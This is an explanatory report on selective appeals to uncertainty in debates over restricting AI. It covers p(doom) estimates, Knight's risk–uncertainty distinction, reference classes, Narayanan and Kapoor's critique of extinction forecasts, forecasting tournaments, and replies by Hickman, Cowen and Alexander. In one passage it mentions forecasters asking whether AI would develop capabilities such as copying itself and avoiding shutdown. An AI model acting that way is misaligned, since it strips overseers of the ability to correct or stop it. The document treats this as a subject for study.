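# Selective appeals to uncertainty in arguments against acting on AI risk

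## The argument from uncertainty and the words it uses

A selective appeal to uncertainty is a way of arguing in which someone rejects one forecast as too uncertain and then relies on another that fails the same standard. It comes up often in disputes about artificial intelligence, because so much in those disputes turns on events without precedent. Some researchers think that AI systems could kill everyone, or leave humanity permanently without a future worth having, and many of them want governments to slow or stop the most advanced work. Other writers answer that nobody has a sound way to estimate how likely such a catastrophe is. In its shortest form their argument has three lines:

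1. Nobody can estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe.
2. Governments should not base policy on what nobody can estimate.
3. So governments should not restrict AI on account of that chance.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a July 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is a careful and detailed version of the argument from uncertainty. Critics reply that the argument's conclusion often depends on other forecasts, which have no better support than the forecasts of risk.

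The reply does not affect line 3 if we read that line narrowly, as only removing one justification for restricting AI. A government might still have other justifications, such as cybercrime, and nothing follows about whether restriction would be wise. But people in a policy dispute usually want the stronger conclusion that governments would do better to leave AI development alone. That conclusion requires an assumption about how an unrestricted future would go, such as that the benefits will be large or that ordinary engineering will keep the systems safe. Near the end of the AI as Normal Technology essay, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restrictions are "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk), and a reader asked below the essay whether uncertainty doesn't apply to both sides.

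### Existential risk and p(doom)

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In this report, the term means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom excludes disasters from which humanity could eventually recover, even horrible ones such as a world war fought with conventional weapons.

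People in the field call their estimate of the probability of this kind of AI catastrophe their p(doom). Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has put his below 0.01%, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put his above 99%. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%.

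Some of this spread is real disagreement, but some arises because people are answering different questions. In 2023 Paul Christiano, later head of research at the US AI Safety Institute, gave about 50% for humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about 20% for extinction. Either number could be called his p(doom). In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Harford (2026) describes a project in which AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. These forecasts point the other way from Hubinger's estimate but don't directly rebut it, because the event and the dates are different. Most of humanity would survive the loss of a billion people, so it need not be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

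Some people who worry about AI doubt these numbers too, not only people who oppose regulation. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 and warned about the technology, told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable". In the same interview, Harford reports, he added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". So Hinton accepts something close to line 1 and is still worried.

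### Credence, and Knight's distinction

A p(doom) is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. A credence depends on what the believer knows, so it can be reasonable even when the feared event was never possible. Before the first atomic test, some of the people building the bomb were concerned that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. Bostrom still classes the test as an existential risk at the time, because the outcome had some subjective probability given what was known then, and he thinks decisions have to rest on the best current estimate of that probability.

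Not everyone agrees that a number of this kind should be called a probability. The classic objection comes from the economist Knight (1921), whose *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* compares three situations. Anyone can calculate the chance of rolling a six with a perfect die without throwing it. Nobody can calculate the chance of a fire in a building from first principles, but an insurer can count how many similar buildings burned. A manufacturer deciding whether to make a large extension to his works can form an estimate, but his situation is so nearly unique that he has too few similar cases to check it against. Knight proposed keeping the word "risk" for the die and the fire, and "uncertainty" for the factory. Economists now use the term "Knightian uncertainty" for cases where nobody can attach a well-founded probability to an outcome.

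Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, drew much the same line. He put roulette on one side and, on the other, the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention. "We simply do not know," he wrote of the second group. The war began two and a half years later. Many of his examples are economic, so anyone who applies his view to AI catastrophe must also apply it to AI's long-run economic benefits.

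If AI catastrophe falls anywhere in this scheme, it falls near the factory and the war. It is unclear how much that helps the argument from uncertainty, because Knight heavily qualified his distinction. He thought that cases differ by degree and that there is probably always some basis of comparison. He observed that business people form an estimate regardless, and then estimate how far to trust it. Where someone faces a single case in isolation, Knight saw "no difference for conduct" between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty. Keynes likewise thought that the need to decide forces people to behave as if they had done the calculation, though he plainly regarded this as a way of overlooking an awkward fact.

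Later economists went further. According to an article from Cambridge Judge Business School, many came to see Knight's distinction as redundant because people can bet on just about anything, so a rational person arguably always acts as if they had exact probabilities in mind. For example, someone who will pay at most 10 pence for a ticket worth £1 if a certain treaty collapses is acting as though the chance of collapse were about 10%. This seems right, but the bet shows only that the person has a number, not that the number is reliable. Line 2 of the argument concerns what a *government* should rely on when it limits what other people may do, and one can hold a definite credence while doubting that it is fit for that purpose.

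### Reference classes

A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new event is. AI as Normal Technology illustrates it with car insurance. To price a policy, an insurer looks at accidents among drivers in the same city, and can narrow the set by age or type of car. The estimate varies somewhat with the choice of set, but not enough to put the insurer out of business.

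With AI, the choice of reference class can determine the answer. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives two candidates. If AI is counted as a major invention, the base rate is about 0%, because there have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture and none killed humanity. If it is counted as a more intelligent successor species, the base rate is about 100%, because there have been about a dozen of those in the human line and, by Alexander's account, each wiped out its predecessor. Neither class is obviously the right one, and Alexander argues that justifying a choice between them is just as hard as answering the original question.

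When somebody complains that AI catastrophe has no reference class, the problem is usually that several loose classes are available and they lead to very different estimates. As Knight remarked, nothing is absolutely unique, and one can always form a class by accepting a loose enough similarity.

### What makes an appeal selective

An appeal to uncertainty is selective, in the sense that matters here, when all four of these conditions hold:

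- The arguer uses a standard S to reject a claim A.
- The arguer's conclusion also needs a claim B.
- B fails S.
- The arguer gives no reason for holding A to S while excusing B.

Alexander called the same fault an isolated demand for rigor in *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (Slate Star Codex, 2014). In one of his examples, economists bring an imaginary official in charge of science a statistically significant finding that minimum wages help the economy. He asks for a stricter significance threshold, and they meet it. He asks for a randomised trial, and they run one. He then worries that other teams ran similar trials and never published them. Each of these demands is sensible. But when another team reports a statistically insignificant trend towards the minimum wage making things worse in six restaurants in one Ohio town, he declares it settled that minimum wages are bad.

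Here A is the claim that minimum wages help, B is the claim that they harm, and S is the official's demand for large, randomised, unbiased evidence. The evidence for B falls much further short of S than the evidence for A does, and he doesn't justify overlooking this. S itself was fine. He could have applied it to both claims and concluded that nobody knows, or relaxed it for both and followed the better study. He could also have justified demanding more evidence for A by showing that a wage rise is very hard to reverse and that delaying one does little harm. His critics would then have had to answer that argument.

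If the critics show that the official was inconsistent, they defeat his argument, but they don't show that minimum wages are good or even harmless. A minimum wage may do harm for reasons that six restaurants could never reveal. The same limit applies to AI. If an opponent of restrictions relies on a forecast of benefits that fails his own standard, his case loses that support, but restricting AI may still be a mistake, and nobody should raise their p(doom) as a result. The same charge of inconsistency applies to a campaigner for restrictions who cites a 20% p(doom) but dismisses forecasts of economic loss as speculation.

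### What "acting" can mean

It matters a good deal which policy the argument is supposed to defeat. "Acting on AI risk" covers at least the following, roughly in order of how much each one takes away from developers:

- Disclosure duties. Developers must report what they know about their models, such as test results and accidents, but may build and release what they like.
- Mandatory testing. Developers must run set tests, or let outsiders run them, before release. If a bad result has no legal consequence this is close to disclosure, and if it can block a release it is a good deal more.
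- Limits on release, for example on publishing a model openly so that anyone can download it.
- Licensing. Developers need permission before they train or release a powerful model.
- A halt to development beyond some level, in one country or by treaty.

Governments can also fund defences, which requires nothing of developers except perhaps some tax. Below, "restriction" means a rule that limits what developers may build or release, so it does not include disclosure or public spending.

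An objection to one policy may not apply to another. A halt gives up whatever benefits the halted systems would have brought, so its supporters need a fairly strong claim about danger. A disclosure duty gives up much less, and it might produce some of the evidence that sceptics say is missing. In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development but favour policies that would help on balance even if the risk were negligible. Someone who quotes them to oppose a reporting requirement is going further than they did.

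These distinctions have become more pressing in late 2026. A hack of the AI-hosting company Hugging Face, carried out with a language model, had already unsettled people when Hubinger gave his figure. Scribner (2026) reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that the public was asking more about p(doom). In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) writes that Jacob Tsimerman, who left mathematical research for AI safety just after winning a Fields Medal, thinks an international treaty to slow AI would do far more for safety than mathematicians can. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that by November more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

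An assessment of the argument should start with its strongest form, Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the extinction estimates. Their case yields four tests for any forecast: whether it has a reference class, whether a tested theory supports it, whether informed forecasts agree closely enough to use, and whether anyone can check the forecasters' skill. The next question is what ignorance supports without help from any other forecast. The same four tests then apply to the claims that AI will bring large benefits, that it is safe by default, and that speeding it up does no harm while restricting it does. A claim that fails might still be excused if there is some reason for one side to carry more of the burden of proof. That question should be settled before choosing a way to decide without a trusted probability, such as using a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

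## Set out the argument in full: Narayanan and Kapoor's case against extinction estimates

In their July 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that existing forecasts of human extinction from AI are far too unreliable to use. They also argue that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom based on numbers that nobody can explain to the people affected. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help on balance even if the risk were negligible. Most of the essay defends the first claim, which someone could accept while still rejecting the conclusion.

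Narayanan and Kapoor make a narrower case than people on either side might expect. They accept in principle that a unique event can be given a probability, and they largely agree with Scott Alexander's defence of the practice. They don't object to extinction forecasts as an academic exercise, or to companies that find them useful. They call their argument empirical, so better evidence could in theory defeat it, though they "aren't holding [their] breath".

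They think a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic: generalise from past cases, deduce the answer from a theory, or offer a personal judgement. A personal judgement needs some support of its own, such as the forecaster's record on other questions. Turned into questions that one can put to any forecast, their case gives four tests:

1. **Reference class.** Is there a set of past cases similar enough to the event that switching to another reasonable set would not change the estimate much?
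2. **Tested theory.** Is there a model of how the event would come about, with parts that someone has checked against observation?
3. **Agreement.** Do informed forecasts agree closely enough that choosing between them would not change the decision?
4. **Checkable skill.** Can anyone measure how good the forecasters are at questions like this one?

A forecast doesn't have to pass all four tests, and each test is a matter of degree. A good election forecaster may have no real theory of elections and still deserve trust because of a long record. Agreement among forecasters is weak support by itself, since people can share a mistake, but wide disagreement shows that many of them are badly wrong.

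### Past cases and tested theories

Narayanan and Kapoor's AI as Normal Technology describes a spectrum of how hard it is to choose a reference class. Coin tosses are at the easy end, followed by car accidents, where the choice of which past drivers to compare with might move an estimate by 20%. Geopolitical events are harder. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, so a Greek exit looked unique, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that one could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Tetlock thinks this kind of reasoning is useful even for events like the collapse of the Soviet Union.

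Narayanan and Kapoor accept that for geopolitics but place extinction from AI much further along the spectrum. Forecasters have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, we can learn nothing from these about whether somebody will build superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

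"Anything" seems too strong. The history of other species since humans arrived is some evidence that a more capable species can destroy a less capable one without particularly meaning to. We can't get a number from this history, because nobody knows how much an AI system would resemble a species. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that past technologies and catastrophes offer qualitative insight, and they need only the weaker claim that no reference class supports a quantitative estimate, which looks right.

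For estimates based on theory, Narayanan and Kapoor use asteroid impacts as a comparison, because they think these are the one existential risk for which a sound calculation exists. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to end civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can use the relation between energy and frequency to extrapolate to larger ones. They then use data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics to estimate the energy needed to throw up enough dust to darken the sky and collapse agriculture worldwide. The risk is the frequency of impacts above that energy. Each step concerns a purely physical system and is constrained by observation.

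Nothing comparable exists for AI. The nearest attempts estimate how much computing power a human-level system would need by assuming it needs about as much as a human brain, then guessing how much a brain uses. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions far more tenuous than those behind asteroid estimates. Even a perfect estimate would only help predict when powerful AI will arrive, not whether people could control it.

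### How far the forecasts disagree

Without a reference class or a theory, forecasters rely on judgement, and their judgements differ enormously. As evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. They call it the most elaborate and best-executed exercise of its kind up to that time.

Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, describes how the tournament worked. The 169 participants were either specialists in a relevant field or superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on mostly short-range political and economic questions. Over four stages, they made individual forecasts, revised them in teams and wrote out their reasons, with prizes for good ones. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked against outcomes for decades, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for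 dates after 2030. Participants also predicted the other participants' forecasts, and earned more the closer they came. The extinction question asked for the probability that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000.

The median AI expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3%. A quarter of the AI experts said 0.25% or less, and a quarter said 12% or more. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and three quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. The superforecasters' lower quartile was too close to zero to read off the institute's graph, so, as Narayanan and Kapoor note in AI as Normal Technology, it differs from the AI experts' upper quartile by a factor of at least 100. The participants still disagreed this much after months in which they had a financial incentive to persuade one another.

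That comparison takes a high forecast from the more worried group and a low one from the less worried group. The gap between the medians is much smaller, a factor of about eight. But quartiles leave out half the participants. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion*, reanalysed all 163 forecasts of AI extinction. Converted from his annual figures, the forecasts run from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to about 37% at the 95th. Those figures exclude seven people who answered exactly zero, six of them superforecasters. Grilo considers zero unreasonable and supposes they meant an astronomically small number.

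The institute's later work has not narrowed the range much. In April and May 2023 it recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and had them study each other's arguments for eight weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the median worried participant moved from 25% to 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The institute also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the groups' estimates closer. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would close the gap by about 5% on average.

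Some of this disagreement is about timing. The worried group put the chance of a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. So the sceptics in that study took AI risk seriously, but they assumed that the world usually changes slowly.

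In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of experts about a less extreme event, an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a median probability of 2% by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The events and the people asked differ between studies, so the figures below don't form a trend.

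| Study | Forecasters | Event by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 3% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of people | 2.13% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people | 12% |
| Collaboration, 2023 | Sceptics | Existential catastrophe from AI | 0.12% |
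| Collaboration, 2023 | Worried participants | Existential catastrophe from AI | 20% |
| Panel, 2026 | Experts, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people | 2% |
| Panel, 2026 | Experts, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people | 10% |

In Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), its staff wrote that forecasts of catastrophic AI risk "vary wildly".

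Whether the estimates agree closely enough to use depends on the decision. After the 2022 tournament, participants said how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to avoid different catastrophes. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share, so the eightfold gap between the medians did not change their top priority for extra resources. When dividing $50 billion from scratch, however, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons ahead of AI. The gap could easily affect whether people would support a halt to AI development, which would require a much greater sacrifice. The extinction estimates arguably pass the agreement test for a modest research budget, but they fail it for a halt.

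### Whether a track record could settle it

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when forecasters disagree about extinction, we can't find out which of them are good, because a forecaster could exaggerate rare risks for a whole career without anyone being able to tell from the forecaster's scores. They support this with a thought experiment.

Two forecasters, F and G, forecast two different sets of events. In both sets the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each forecaster knows the true probability of every event in their set. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G never reports less than 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. F is therefore the better forecaster. How many forecasts would F and G have to make before F had a 95% chance of the better score?

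Forecasters commonly use two scoring rules. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster gets the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever actually happened, so a confident mistake costs a great deal. Under the Brier score, a forecaster pays the squared difference between their probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. With ε for G's floor of 0.01, the derivation in a footnote to the AI as Normal Technology essay goes like this:

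- G's floor matters only for events with a true probability below ε, and those make up a fraction ε of all events.
- On those events F's average advantage is of order ε under the log score and ε² under the Brier score.
- Averaged over all events, F's advantage is therefore of order ε² or ε³, which is one in ten thousand or one in a million.
- Luck moves the scores by much more. Each score has a variance of about 0.1, so over N forecasts the average still wobbles by about √(0.1/N).
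- For the wobble to be smaller than F's advantage, N has to be of order 1/ε⁴ for the log score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score.

With ε at 0.01, this comes to about a hundred million forecasts on the log score and a trillion on the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a systematic overestimate of rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

The orders of magnitude are correct for the situation they describe, in which F and G answer different questions. But this makes detection much harder than it needs to be, because most of the noise comes from one of them happening to face more surprising events than the other. A tournament can remove this noise by giving both the same questions. F and G then give identical answers and get identical scores whenever the true probability is above 1%, so only the questions below 1% can separate them. An organiser can find those questions without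 knowing the true probabilities, because they are the ones on which G answers 1%.

The following calculation is not Narayanan and Kapoor's. Suppose F and G answer the same independent questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1%. On a question with true probability p, F's expected lead on the log score is

p ln(p/0.01) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.99).

Averaged over that range of p, F's lead is about 0.0025 per question, or ε/4, and its variance is also about 0.0025. After N questions, F's expected total lead is 0.0025N, with a standard deviation of √(0.0025N). F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations above zero, so N is about 1.645²/0.0025, or roughly 1,100. This assumes the total follows a bell curve, which makes N somewhat too low when only five or six of the 1,100 events will happen. An exact count gives nearer 1,400. The number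 is similar for the Brier score, not a trillion. If the true probabilities ran from 0 to 1, as in the original thought experiment, only one question in a hundred would be informative, and it would take about 110,000 questions to separate F and G on the log score.

So a tournament could detect an overestimate of this kind. The 2022 tournament had only 172 questions, so 1,100 rare-event questions would be a heavy load for human volunteers, but much less so for software. Alexander (*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions, whereas a team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. Larger overestimates would take fewer questions to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who says 1% for events whose real chance is one in a million. If 300 such events each had a 1% chance,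 the chance that none of them happened would be only about 5%, so 300 questions without an event would count heavily against that forecaster.

Two parts of their argument survive this. First, the number of questions needed grows as the floor shrinks. It is roughly 11/ε for a floor of ε, so exposing a forecaster whose floor is one in a million would take about 11 million questions. Second, scores can show that a forecaster says 1% too often, but they can't show whether one in a million or one in ten million is the better estimate.

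The more important surviving part of the argument is that skill at forecasting one kind of event may not carry over to a different kind. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without giving any evidence, that aliens will land within a year. That record shouldn't lead anyone to expect aliens. Similarly, someone could answer thousands of questions about rare floods and bank failures perfectly and still have no special insight into extinction from AI. Alexander leaves open how far forecasting skill carries over to less traditional questions, even for the AI systems that now do so well on ordinary ones.

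Nobody can yet use forecasters' real scores to choose between 0.38% and 3% either. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the 38 tournament questions that have since resolved. The correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risks was close to zero. This is only weak evidence that no link exists, because the sample is small and the groups differed little in accuracy.

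The same results count against a remark in the 2024 essay. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who relies on these estimates should prefer the superforecasters', since past research found that domain experts forecast less well. On the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the experts did better on AI. For example, an AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the following 18 months of progress and also found that superforecasters had underestimated it more than AI experts had. However, accurate forecasts of how fast AI improves don't guarantee accurate forecasts of whether it will kill anyone.

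### Reasons to suspect inflated estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue in AI as Normal Technology that the estimates are probably too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and someone who believes that can reasonably think the change might be terrible. In the AI safety community, they say, a high p(doom) has become a way of showing commitment. Forecasting as a hobby also attracts people who already worry about existential risk. A shared bias like this in election forecasts would become obvious after a few elections, but extinction forecasts can't be checked against repeated outcomes and corrected.

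There is some evidence for this. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the 2022 participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people would be. They think this fits people who look for confirming evidence when there is less risk of an embarrassing result. Asking people for forecasts may add to the problem. The institute's post *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* says that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero, but give it far too much weight once asked to think about it.

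Other evidence is ambiguous. In the tournament, participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts also gave lower estimates of extinction from AI, with medians of 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among experts. Hadshar thinks this could be a reason to favour lower numbers, but warns that the superforecasters may have scored well only because they are a small social group who know each other's views. A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned. This could be because the safety community talks its members into high estimates, or because people become worried as they learn more about the risks.

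Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about scoring incentives is less convincing. The log score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a 0% chance to something that then happens, and no comparable penalty for saying 1% too often. They infer that a forecaster with a wide range of possible estimates does best to report the higher end. But as they acknowledge in a footnote, the log score rewards reporting the mean of the range. Suppose a forecaster thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. The mean, 5.05%, looks closer to the top, but reporting it doesn't inflate the estimate. It's the probability the forecaster should use when making a decision, because it gives each possibility its proper weight.

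There are presumably biases in the other direction too. For example, people who think AI is dangerous may avoid careers in building it. Narayanan and Kapoor mention reasons for underestimation but find them less persuasive, and set them aside because they think the burden of evidence falls on those who want restrictions. Wherever that burden falls, an argument from bias can at most show which way an estimate is likely to be wrong, not by how much, so it can't justify reducing a 3% estimate to a negligible one.

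### What happens when officials use the numbers

In a cost-benefit analysis, an official multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, so a 10% chance of a loss counts the same as a certain loss a tenth the size. Some people count all the future lives that extinction would prevent, which makes the loss so large that AI risk becomes the top priority at almost any probability. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a minute chance of eternal hell outweighs everything else. The difficulty remains when only people alive today are counted, since a 1% chance of eight billion deaths amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance to 800,000.

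This would be a poor argument if it meant only that the risk is too small to bother with, because that claim needs the kind of estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has. A 3% probability also isn't Pascalian, since people insure their houses against less likely fires. But Narayanan and Kapoor make a good point about sensitivity. With so much at stake, the recommendation depends almost entirely on the probability, so a hundredfold error in the probability becomes a hundredfold error in how much sacrifice seems justified.

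They also doubt that officials understand the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought 15% was about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist. In their view, experts turn vague fears into precise-looking figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

Another objection, made in a reader's comment below the AI as Normal Technology essay, is that a policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, and a p(doom) doesn't contain that information. One can estimate the danger from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect them, then estimate how much deflection would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because companies already work on making their systems controllable in order to sell them. The commenter's conclusion that this makes the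 whole probabilistic approach useless goes too far, since forecasters can answer conditional questions, as the institute's 2026 panel did for slow and rapid progress. But those conditions were about the pace of AI, and a government would need forecasts of what happens with and without a particular rule.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't conclude that governments should do nothing, and they think forecasting has a place in AI policy. They approve of forecasts of milestones, such as scores on capability tests or effects on employment, because these events are neither unique nor rare and a forecaster can build up a record on them. But they worry about how milestones are defined. In 2024 more than 1,300 forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040 at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little for policy, because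 the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams. Milestone forecasts can also vary a good deal. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Hickman's reply

Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus who previously worked at the Forecasting Research Institute, argues in a reply defending probabilities that everyone who discusses AI policy makes forecasts, whether or not they use numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves discuss policies that would help even if the risk were "negligible". Different readers will interpret that word very differently, whereas numbers at least let people see how far apart they are.

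Hickman also thinks that a missing reference class is a poor reason to stop forecasting. There are few past cases of nuclear escalation, but governments still have to ask how an attempt by Ukraine to retake Crimea would affect the odds. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that repeating the tournament might produce different numbers, but Hickman considers that a benefit, because forecasts should change as news arrives. Her example is a Metaculus question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The community's estimate rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Al Jazeera ran the headline "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine" on 9 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February.

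This is a good example of what forecasting can do, but it doesn't answer the argument about extinction. The question resolved within weeks, the forecasters could watch troop movements, and anyone could check afterwards who had been right. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of that kind. Hickman suggests that people who keep getting the pace of AI right also deserve more trust about its dangers. That is reasonable, but the tournament's resolved questions don't support it so far.

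Her more useful suggestion is that policymakers should care less about the exact p(doom) than about what would come before a catastrophe. A forecaster who can't defend 3% over 0.3% may still be able to say which events would make them much more worried, and a government can watch for those events. The 2023 collaboration somewhat supports this, because most of the sceptics did not find theoretical arguments for AI risk persuasive but said real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept nearly all of this, since forecasts of warning signs are milestone forecasts.

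Hickman's other challenge is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to address. They write that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk, and they recommend policies that suit a range of possible risk estimates. She asks how large the increase would be and which range they mean. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they could answer either question.

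## Check what ignorance alone supports

Suppose Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has an estimate of the risk of extinction from AI that a government could use. That is a fact about the estimates, but people often draw a conclusion from it about the risk itself, usually that it is small. The economist Tyler Cowen came close to doing this in a March 2023 essay, and the dispute over whether he did helps show what conclusions ignorance alone can support.

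### Cowen's radical agnosticism

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), Cowen writes that nearly all living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history". Their country's dominance over much of the world kept them fairly safe, and they saw no truly radical technological change. He says AI will bring such change, and compares it to the printing press, which made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible but also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Nobody in Gutenberg's time had any real idea what was coming, and Cowen thinks the same was true of fire and fossil fuels. Still, he writes that anyone replaying history "would take the printing press in a heartbeat".

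He infers that nobody can predict the medium-term or long-term effects of AI either, including the people who build it. He doesn't think one should answer a detailed case for extinction on the same terms. Instead, he says, "Radical agnosticism is the correct response, where all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely." He considers AI catastrophe a distant possibility, like every other future anyone might imagine.

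Cowen also explains why people who think about the subject for a long time tend to become gloomy. It is easier to destroy than to create, and easier to describe destruction than to describe how a complicated society holds together. This bias is plausible, but we can't tell from it how far off the estimates are, and the same is true of the biases that Narayanan and Kapoor suspect.

An obvious objection is that nobody would board a plane if they were radically uncertain whether it could land. Cowen replies that staying on the ground isn't an option. He argues that the calm period will end anyway, so people should ask whether they will get something in return for the upheaval. He thinks AI would bring cheap intelligence, help against other existential risks and perhaps a longer period of American leadership. If America waited, China might get there first, and he sees no realistic chance of an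 international agreement. "So we should take the plunge," he concludes, though he supports research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and has funded some of it.

Agnosticism supports very little of this conclusion. Cowen also needs at least three forecasts: that upheaval is coming with or without AI, that AI's benefits will be large, and that other countries won't agree to wait. He writes that the good will "considerably outweigh the bad", which a radical agnostic can't know. Without those forecasts, his agnosticism gives no reason for or against taking the plunge.

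Cowen's choice of precedents also matters. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Aschenbrenner describes artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work) as the most powerful weapon anyone will have made. He rejects both shutting AI down and simply going ahead, and proposes a crash programme on alignment modelled on the American effort to develop COVID vaccines. Someone who thinks of the atomic bomb instead of the printing press can agree with Cowen that nobody foresees very much and still want considerable caution.

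### The safe uncertainty fallacy

In his reply on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accuses Cowen of the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is arguing that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%, so he too thought humanity would probably survive, but he objected to inferring this from complete uncertainty. He said he had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's argument, so he tested three reconstructions of it on an imaginary case in which astronomers see an alien starship, 100 miles long, approaching Earth. If radical uncertainty were ever reassuring, it should be reassuring in this case.

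The first reconstruction starts from a low base rate. Almost nothing has ever threatened to kill all of humanity, so moving away from "very unlikely" takes strong evidence, and with so much uncertainty there is none. Alexander answers that alien starships have no base rate, because none has come before, and the same goes for AI more capable than people. One can borrow a base rate from something similar, but his two candidates, major inventions and successor species, give rates of about 0% and about 100%.

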